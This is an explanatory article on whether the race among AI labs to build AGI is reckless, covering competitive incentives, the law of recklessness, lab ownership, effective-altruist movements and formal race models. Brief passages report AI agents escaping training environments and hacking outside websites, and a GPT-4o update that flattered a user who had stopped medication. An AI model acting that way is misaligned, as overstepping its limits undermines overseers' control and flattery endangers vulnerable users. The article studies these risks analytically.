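# Is the race to build artificial general intelligence reckless, and what drives it?

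## The two claims, and the companies and movements they concern

The race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a competition among a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of the competitors say the result could be catastrophic. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them called for a slower pace during 2026, but all three companies are still in the race.

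Critics explain the race to build artificial general intelligence with two claims, which they often treat as one. The first, about incentives, is that competition rewards each company for taking risks that none would choose if the same rule bound them all. The second, about origins, is that longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists, members of three overlapping movements that feared this technology early, helped found and fund the companies that now race to build it.

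Either claim could be true without the other. If the founders of every AI company had only wanted to sell software and had never read about extinction, each company would still have a reason to skimp on precautions, provided that being first paid well enough. The incentive claim would then be true and the origins claim false. The reverse would be true if worried altruists had started and financed every company but rivals had no effect on how careful each one was, perhaps because customers desert a firm whose product misbehaves. The claims also have different practical implications. If incentives are the problem, a binding rule would help whoever the founders were, whereas the origins claim, if right, is mainly a lesson for philanthropists and people choosing careers, and learning it would not slow any company down today.

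The origins claim also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that people from these movements took part. The strong version is that without them there would have been no race, or a later and slower one. A grant record can establish the weak version but not the strong one, which depends on what would have happened without the grant.

### The vocabulary of racing

Companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as a system that does most economically valuable work better than people. A system could meet one definition and fail another, so two people may agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A frontier lab ("lab" for short) is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

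Firms that sell the same thing compete, but they are in a race only when arriving first brings an advantage regardless of the product's quality. Two drug companies working towards the same patent are in a race, unlike two bakeries on the same street, because the company that files second may get nothing. The prize is how much more the winner gains than the others by being first. Much of the argument about AI depends on the size of this prize, which nobody knows.

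In a race to the bottom on safety, rivals cut precautions in response to one another until all of them take more risk than any of them wants. Road haulage supplies an everyday example. Suppose two firms bid for the same overnight contract, and either can promise an earlier delivery by letting its drivers skip a rest stop. If one does so, the other loses the contract unless it follows. Once both have done it, neither has an advantage and the drivers are tired, although both owners would have preferred that everybody rested. An owner who rests his drivers on his own initiative is admirable but will probably lose the contract. Many countries address this problem by limiting driving hours and requiring a recording device in the cab. This is a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once.

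A second problem is that the tired driver may hit a family in a car. The haulier takes the family's loss into account only as far as courts and insurers make him pay for it. Economists call harm that falls on others, and that the person causing it doesn't count, an externality. Even a haulier with no rivals would give it too little weight.

The two problems are easy to confuse, but the difference matters for AI. If the labs are only in a race to the bottom, a rule they would all willingly sign is enough, because each is taking more risk than it wants. If there is also an externality, the labs could agree on a level of risk that suits them all but might still be far too high for the billions of people who would bear it without sharing in the profits.

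Labs can also restrain themselves without a common rule. One way is pacing, which means deliberately advancing more slowly than they could. Another is adopting a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards.

The worst outcome in dispute is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, for instance through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Haulage became safer partly because people studied crashes, but human extinction would leave nobody to study what went wrong. Formal models often express the danger as a hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, if one has not happened yet.

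### What counts as reckless

In ordinary speech, "reckless" covers almost any conduct that the speaker finds rash. Criminal law defines it more narrowly. One influential definition is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many US states drew on. Under the Code, a person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of harm, where doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. Someone who is practically certain of causing the harm acts knowingly, which is worse, while someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is merely negligent.

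The test has three parts (conscious disregard, a substantial risk, no justification), and people can dispute each of them for AI.

Conscious disregard is the subjective part of the test, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, and depends on what the defendant actually knew. A lab head who sincerely regards extinction as science fiction is therefore not reckless about extinction, though he may be negligent. Anyone who signed the 2023 statement would find that defence hard to use. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. Such a warning is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk its lawyers can think of. A lab might also reply that it spends heavily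 on safety and so disregards nothing. That reply seems to me to need details, because a lab can take some precautions and still disregard a risk, like a driver who wears a seat belt but does a hundred miles an hour through a village.

The Code gives no number for "substantial". It refers to the nature of the risk as well as its degree, so one could argue that a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everybody is substantial even though the same chance of denting a car is trivial. Someone who puts the chance of killing everybody at one in a billion can accept that reasoning and still deny that the risk is substantial.

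Justification is the hardest part. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the rule, quotes a 1955 comment by the Code's drafters. Their example is a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient, but who reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. He is not reckless, despite the enormous risk. Labs defend themselves in much the same way, arguing that if they stop, a less careful rival will get there first, so there is no safer option. The competition described in the incentive claim may therefore both explain why a lab takes the risk and serve as the lab's excuse.

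The comparison with the surgeon is imperfect because his patient stands to gain from the operation and has normally agreed to it, while nobody has asked the public about AGI. The surgeon's belief must also be reasonable, and the Hong Kong textbook treats this part of the test as objective, so a lab head's own conviction does not settle it. The drafters conceded that no formula settles it either. After weighing everything, the jury has to decide whether to condemn the conduct, and two people who agree on every fact about AI could still reach different verdicts.

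The Code is also hard to apply to a race because it covers one actor at a time. Each lab might reasonably believe that leaving the race would change little, while the labs together run a risk that no sensible person would choose. The race can therefore be reckless as a whole even if no individual lab is.

### The labs

| Lab | Founded | Founders | Owner or main backers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
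| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Google, which bought it in 2014 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; backers include Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah | Public shareholders; Amazon and Google hold large stakes |
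| xAI | 2023 | Elon Musk and others | Merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company |
| Meta's AI group | 2013, as Facebook AI Research | Mark Zuckerberg, with Yann LeCun as first head | Meta |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | High-Flyer, Liang's Chinese hedge fund |

The closest rivalry is between OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the two as neck and neck since 2023. Their valuations are also fairly close. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI raised money that month at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

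Some backers have invested in more than one lab. Google owns DeepMind and also 13.7% of Anthropic, while Amazon holds 14.7% of Anthropic, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports from the company's filing. Amazon also committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI loses less than either lab does when the other wins, so it has less at stake in which one wins. Nairametrics also reported that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion, which would bring outside investors into the Chinese lab as well.

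Owning shares in a lab is different from controlling it. Anthropic's founders hold about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers. Yet a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, the "PBC" after its name in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit. A nonprofit controls OpenAI and held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

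These arrangements matter to the incentive claim because they mean Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot simply outvote its founders and order them to go faster. If competition forces the company to speed up, the pressure must come from something else, such as the need for new capital or the fear of losing customers and staff.

### The movements

Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as those alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that present choices can affect their lives. Extinction would prevent all those lives, so longtermists give unusual weight to existential risks, even improbable ones. Critics answer that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that the view can draw attention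 away from people who need help today.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It got its name in 2011. Many of its members have no particular interest in AI and give to global health or animal welfare.

The rationalist community grew up around blogs, especially LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Rationalists study probability and common errors of human judgement, and the danger of superhuman AI has been one of their main interests from early on.

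From the late 2000s, effective altruism, longtermism and the rationalist movement drew on many of the same people and donors, but they remain distinct. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets doesn't have to be a longtermist. A rationalist who expects AI to kill everyone within twenty years can object for the sake of people alive now, without any theory about future generations.

Three organisations recur in the story:

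- **The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)** belongs to the rationalist side. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the aim of speeding AI up. He then came to see the technology as a danger, and the institute turned to studying the risks. It took its present name in 2013 and now campaigns for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people.
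- **Open Philanthropy** belongs to effective altruism. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) puts it; Coefficient Giving is the name it adopted in November 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* puts the couple's giving through it at more than $4 billion, spread over global health, animals, AI safety and the EA community itself.
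- **The Future of Life Institute**, which the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others set up in 2014, works on existential risks. It is closest to longtermism in its concerns, and effective altruists and rationalists have both moved in its circles.

Money crossed these lines. Open Philanthropy, for instance, recommended grants to MIRI of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

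It is often unclear who belongs to each of the three movements, which makes the origins claim harder to test. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI. He spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2015 and later called MacAskill's book on longtermism a close match for his own philosophy, but he never formally joined the movement. The claim looks much stronger if he is counted as part of the movement than if he is left out. Even people who agree that AGI could end humanity may disagree about what to do, with some concluding that nobody should build it and others that careful people should build it first.

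### What each kind of evidence could settle

A formal model can show how much rivals will cut precautions if its assumptions hold and they gain enough from being first, but it cannot establish that real labs face those incentives. Experiments with volunteers help a little because they test whether people respond to such incentives as the model predicts, though a student playing for a few dollars may behave very differently from a chief executive.

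Financial data can show how much money is at stake and who supplies it. The record of releases, tests and accidents can show what the labs did and in what order. If a lab shortens its safety testing in the week a rival launches a product, the timing fits the incentive claim, but the lab may have found a quicker test. Testimony from insiders could help decide between these explanations, though people tend to describe their own motives more favorably than those of a former employer.

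For the origins claim, founding documents and grant records can show who helped start the companies and who funded them, but not whether the companies would have existed without those people. Judging that requires a comparison with others who had similar plans, money and talent at the time, and the answer will be an estimate.

Neither a model of the race nor a record of what labs did shows cause on its own. The case for a cause is stronger when a model's prediction could have turned out wrong but matches the record. One such prediction might be that labs cut testing when a rival is close behind and restore it once they must all follow the same rule.

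## The first formal model: why rivals give up safety that all of them want

The earliest formal model of the race to build AI gives a reason why a lab might cut its testing when a rival is close behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the race as a game simple enough to solve by hand. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risks, published the eight-page report, and a journal published a version in 2016.

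### The game

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which combines talent, money and anything else that determines how fast it could go without precautions. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

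After that, only the winner's safety matters. With probability s the AI works, and the winner gets a payoff of 1 while every other team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as the disaster.

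A firm that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity, even if the two chief executives are friends. Enmity is also the size of the prize, since the winner of a safe race gets e more than each loser.

In the model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because it would have nobody to outrun. All the danger therefore comes from competition. The model includes no externality, meaning harm to bystanders that a team doesn't take into account. Later work such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the two effects and models the race over time.

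### What a narrow lead does

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D, because it has to make up the gap in capability. It then wins, with a payoff of almost s − D. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI turns out safe, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. Overtaking does not pay as long as

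s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader's payoff is its own safety level, so it wants to be as safe as it can without losing the lead. It settles on s = D/e, or on complete safety if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

When the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, a leader with a safety of 0.8 would lose to a second team with a safety just under 0.6. Winning would be worth nearly 0.6 to the second team and staying behind only 0.4, so it would overtake. The leader would then lower its safety slightly to get back in front, the second team would respond by lowering its own, and this would continue until the leader reached 0.4. At that point the second team gets 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, so the cutting stops. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is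 1 and the lead is the same, the leader's safety at equilibrium is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Both teams would have preferred a rule that made them completely safe. Under it, with enmity at 0.5, the leader would still have won, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the second team would have got 0.5 instead of 0.2. Without the rule, the teams gave up safety that both wanted, as the incentive claim describes.

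The agreement is more fragile when enmity is 1. The losing team then gets nothing from a rival's success, so a team that already knows it will lose gains nothing from a safety rule. Teams can agree on such a rule more easily before anyone knows who is ahead, or if the loser gets a share of the prize.

### More teams, and skill against risk-taking

More teams make the race more dangerous because they make a large lead less likely. Suppose each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and 1. Their capabilities divide that range into n + 1 intervals with the same average length. The leader's margin over the second team is one of these intervals, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at 1, safety equals the lead, so the average chance of disaster is n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. With enmity at 0.5, the risk is lower but rises more, from 42% for two teams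 to 67% for five.

These figures depend on how much capability matters relative to safety. If both run from 0 to 1, a team with no capability can drop every precaution and tie with the most capable team possible, if that team is completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues instead let capability run from 0 to a number µ. If µ is 4, the most capable team possible can be completely safe and still beat any team whose capability is below 3. Raising µ always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and every team abandons all its precautions.

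Nobody can do much about µ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

### The finding about information

The strangest result is how the teams' knowledge affects their safety. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety slightly, that chance rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. The cut also adds an equal amount of risk, but only in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if it exceeds 1.

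If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble and strong ones are careful. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
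| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own. When teams know only their own capability, a winner that takes risks must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When they know every team's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which is much more common if µ is large.

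In some cases, though, full information is safer than private information. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42% with full information and 56% with private information. Extra teams can also lower the risk when information is private and skill matters a lot, because a larger group is less likely to contain only weak teams. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

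In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added the condition that the results "persist in more realistic models". The information result has persisted only in part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the game so that a team with a lower score can still win by luck. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, their model gives the same D/e formula. When luck plays a large enough role, full information becomes safer than private information, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private information at every level of luck.

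Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief. In 1961 the Americans learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States built most of its missiles after learning this, and had more than a thousand by 1965, which weakens the example.

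In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one commenter raised a different doubt, that a lab might spend far more on safety once its leaders believed their current work posed an existential risk. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot become more careful after learning of such a risk. The commenter's point seems right, and it makes the finding a poor argument for keeping labs ignorant of their own progress.

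### When firms are careful anyway

If the logic of the game held everywhere, drug companies would sell unsafe drugs to get to market first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argues that they generally do not because regulation, lawsuits and customers make a drug company pay for most of the harm it does. This keeps competition from pushing safety below a level people can accept.

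Markets alone can give firms much of the incentive they need to make products safe when buyers know how safe a product is and care about it, and when the seller hopes to deal with them again. An unsafe product then sells for less and damages the firm's reputation. When buyers cannot judge safety, courts can make the firm compensate the injured, and regulators can set a minimum standard in advance.

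Askell and colleagues thought that each of these pressures was weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as they cannot inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, and even its developers may misjudge it. Many of the people it harms will not be customers. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company could ever pay, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Regulators need to understand the technology in unusual detail, and a company that dislikes their rules can move abroad. If progress came suddenly, none of these pressures might have time to take effect.

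The remaining option is for the companies to cooperate on safety, which they can do while competing on everything else. Askell and colleagues compare what a company expects to get from being careful with what it expects from skimping on safety, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. As an invented example, suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both skimp, while a company that skimps alone gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. Each company then does better by skimping, whatever the other does. If the threat of lawsuits cuts the payoff from skimping alone from 4 to 2, a company does better by being careful as long as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. If, in addition, a careful company whose rival skimps gets 0.5 instead of 0, the chance that its rival will be careful only has to be above one in three.

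Labs are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, when they would gain more if all were careful, when they would do worse if all were careless, when a lab loses less by being careful alone, and when it gains less by cheating. Repeated dealings also help, because a lab that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later.

Industries have tried to police themselves before, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues note that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. A likely reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can punish offenders.

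Another way to change the payoffs is to shrink the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added to Armstrong and colleagues' game a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose again that the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, and that the winner gives half its profits to causes that every firm values 60% as much as having the money itself. By their formulas, effective enmity drops from 0.5 to about 0.31 and safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.51, even after giving half the money away, and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.35. The weak point is enforcement, because a firm that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts.

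OpenAI's charter contains a more direct pledge. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it, though OpenAI would decide whether the project qualified. In the game, this would cut enmity towards that rival to zero and reduce the number of teams by one.

### How well the assumptions hold

The model's assumption that one team wins the race outright is the one most open to doubt. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneer, because they can learn from its research and mistakes. AI development may also be a race to stay ahead that never ends. Investors have valued both OpenAI and Anthropic very highly, which suggests that they expect room for more than one winner, though they may only be hedging because they don't know which will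 win. If a team that comes second still does well, enmity is low and the model predicts more safety.

In a race without a finishing line, however, a losing team can cause an accident too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), AI agents from leading labs have in recent months escaped their training environments and hacked outside websites, before any lab had won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out what happens when the loser's precautions count as well as the winner's. Each team is still slowed by all of its own caution, but that caution now protects only part of the outcome. With two ignorant teams, no luck, µ and enmity both set to 1, and both teams' precautions counting equally, the risk rises from 50% to 75%.

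The model also assumes that safety work always slows development, as does *To regulate or not* (2019), which describes an evolutionary version of the race. Askell and colleagues observe that safety work may speed development up somewhat, but the argument still holds if spending the same money elsewhere would have sped it up more.

But the result depends heavily on how much safety slows a team down. Suppose each unit of safety takes only k units off a team's score. The second team must then cut its safety by D/k to overtake, and the leader can keep its safety at D/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. At k = 0.4 the leader is completely safe.

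The game leaves out time. Its teams lose nothing under a rule that makes them all equally careful, because the same team wins and nobody minds waiting. A real rule would delay medicines and profits as well as dangers, which gives real labs a reason to resist it. Leaving out time also hides a danger of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a simple picture in which a lab is safe only while its knowledge of how to control AI stays ahead of what its AI can do. A faster race leaves less time for safety research at each stage, so that knowledge can fall behind even at a lab that skips no tests.

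Finally, the teams in the game all know how much safety a given level of precaution provides. Real labs do not, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even those trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

One mistaken team can greatly raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that the second team, 0.2 behind, thinks the danger is a myth and takes no precautions. To stay in front, the leader must cut its own safety to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%, even if enmity is only 0.5. Giving up would be worse, because the second team's AI would then be certain to cause a disaster. In this version of the game, the leader is right to use the familiar excuse that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, but only because it has judged its rival accurately. A lab that merely imagined a reckless rival would cut its precautions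 just as far.

### Whether careful products sell better

Some of the people in the race deny that safety holds a company back. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said, "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that Anthropic's way of competing can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions instead of undercutting them. In the model, this would mean that sales won by caution pay for researchers and computing power, so k is low and perhaps negative. If the Amodeis are right, Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning still holds, but the danger largely disappears.

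Some evidence supports this. Anthropic kept testing its products for safety when competitors were about to ship theirs, according to Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*, yet its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to more than $4 billion within months. Businesses supplied 80% of that revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* says the focus on safety helped win over large companies. Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026) offers a reason: a firm's lawyers and engineers can more easily approve a model that behaves the same way every time.

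However, Anthropic may have grown mainly because of its models' capability rather than safety. Mint also describes the models as popular with programmers, and programmers who pick the model that writes the best code are choosing it for its capability. One company's success isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Customers also reward only the safety they can see. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, and in one case the chatbot praised a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices. People noticed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The market worked quickly because the fault was visible and the company could undo it. But customers cannot compare suppliers on an extra month spent checking whether a model might one day escape human control, and most of the benefit of that check would go to people who never bought anything.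 Some of the work that makes a model predictable in an office may also reduce this larger danger, but only as a side effect of what customers pay for.

When buyers and investors cannot check how cautious a lab is, a reputation for caution may be enough to attract them, and it costs less than actual caution. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times said the labs' warnings about their own technology could appeal to investors before a share sale.

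Some customers want fewer restrictions, too. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, reported for CNN that the Pentagon had told Anthropic to drop its ethical restrictions or lose a $200 million contract and be blacklisted. Limits on how a customer may use a model differ from tests of whether it is safe, so this does not quite refute Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's decision that same week to loosen its core safety policy is harder for her to answer. The company did so to give itself more freedom to grow in a competitive market, and it would have had little need to if caution earned back what it cost.

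## Models of 2025 and 2026: the number of firms, hidden progress and common rules

The 2013 game leaves out time, so it cannot show whether a lab would slow down in response to a rival, or how much a year of delay would improve safety. Economists took up these questions in 2025 and 2026, when the heads of several labs were starting to call for a slower pace. In all the economists' models, competition can push labs to go faster than they would jointly choose, but the models differ on whether a greater danger would make labs more careful.

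### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely once it arrives.

Suppose an industry has a fixed amount of computing power. If one firm owns all of it, spending more on safety only makes it wait longer for AGI. A firm with rivals that does the same also becomes less likely to win the race. The more rivals a firm has, the more of the prize it can take from others by speeding up, so when more firms share the same computing power, they put a larger part of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

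An invented example, simpler than their model, illustrates this. Suppose each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the firms' spending on speed, and the chance of catastrophe is the fraction of its budget that the winner spent on speed. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 0. If it ends in catastrophe, every firm gets −1. In equilibrium, each firm spends 20% of its budget on speed when there are two firms, 25% when there are three and 27% when there are four, and the chance of catastrophe is the same percentage. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.2 with two firms, zero with three and −0.09 with four.

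All four firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would get −0.25, because the other three would keep racing. In this example the critical market size is three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found such a cutoff in their own model. In markets below the critical size, firms expect to gain from AGI, while in markets above it they race even though they expect to lose.

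Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is one explanation for why some lab heads warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. Bueno de Mesquita added that such requests need not be public-spirited, since a rule that binds everyone also helps the firm that asks for it.

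Many proposals for regulation would limit computing power, but in the model the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on which side of the critical market size the industry is on. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a small industry. Dziuda suggested combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious project run or funded by a government could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. So could a single firm's commitment to safety, if its rivals believed it, because they should then slow down too.

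The weakest assumption behind the result about the number of firms is that labs share a fixed pool of resources. In practice, the total that investors put into labs can grow or shrink. A promising new lab may attract money that would otherwise have gone to property or oil, and two labs that merge may raise less together than they did apart. If new firms bring their own resources, total spending changes with the number of firms, and the result for a fixed pool does not show what happens to the risk.

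### A catastrophe that costs everyone the same

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reached a bleaker conclusion about racing at a loss. The model, first drafted in December 2025, has two players, companies or countries, that each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets nearly all of the prize, but a catastrophe would ruin both.

A simplified version shows the main idea. In it, a deployment goes wrong with probability q, in which case each player loses D, and a safe deployment is worth V to whoever deploys first. A player who expects its rival to deploy at any moment can deploy first, which is worth (1 − q)V − qD on average, or let the rival do so, which is worth −qD. Both options include the expected loss qD, so deploying first is better by (1 − q)V, however large D is. If q is 0.5, V is 10 and D is 100, deploying first is worth −45 and coming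 second is worth −50.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows with the size of the catastrophe, D, because a larger D makes deployment a worse bet without giving anyone a reason to wait. Tan expects that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not stop the race either, because the prize would still be there. Two remedies follow from the model. Making the deployer legally liable for a disaster would shift more of the loss onto the deployer, so the loss would no longer cancel out when a player compares deploying with waiting. Sharing the prize, as in the windfall clause, would make coming second less bad.

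The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would wait as long as the first player did, waiting would avoid the catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players decide whether to cooperate before any race has begun. In their model, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan argues that the race is already under way, so each player takes its rival's acceleration as given. This assumption may be too pessimistic for companies that watch each other closely and can change speed at any time.

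### When rivals slow down without a rule

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that respond to each other continuously. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

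A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. They can race at full speed forever, or they can pace, which means advancing at speed g, in step with the threshold, and taking no risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. If two firms both start at the threshold and race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if they pace, but they face the hazard λ. When λ is smaller than that gain, racing pays better for both firms, and neither would keep pacing forever. When λ is larger, both would rather pace.

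Suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, which is more than the (1 − g)(α − β) it loses when the rival slows too. But the leader escapes the hazard until the rival catches up. If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing for a while even on its own, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not. If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.

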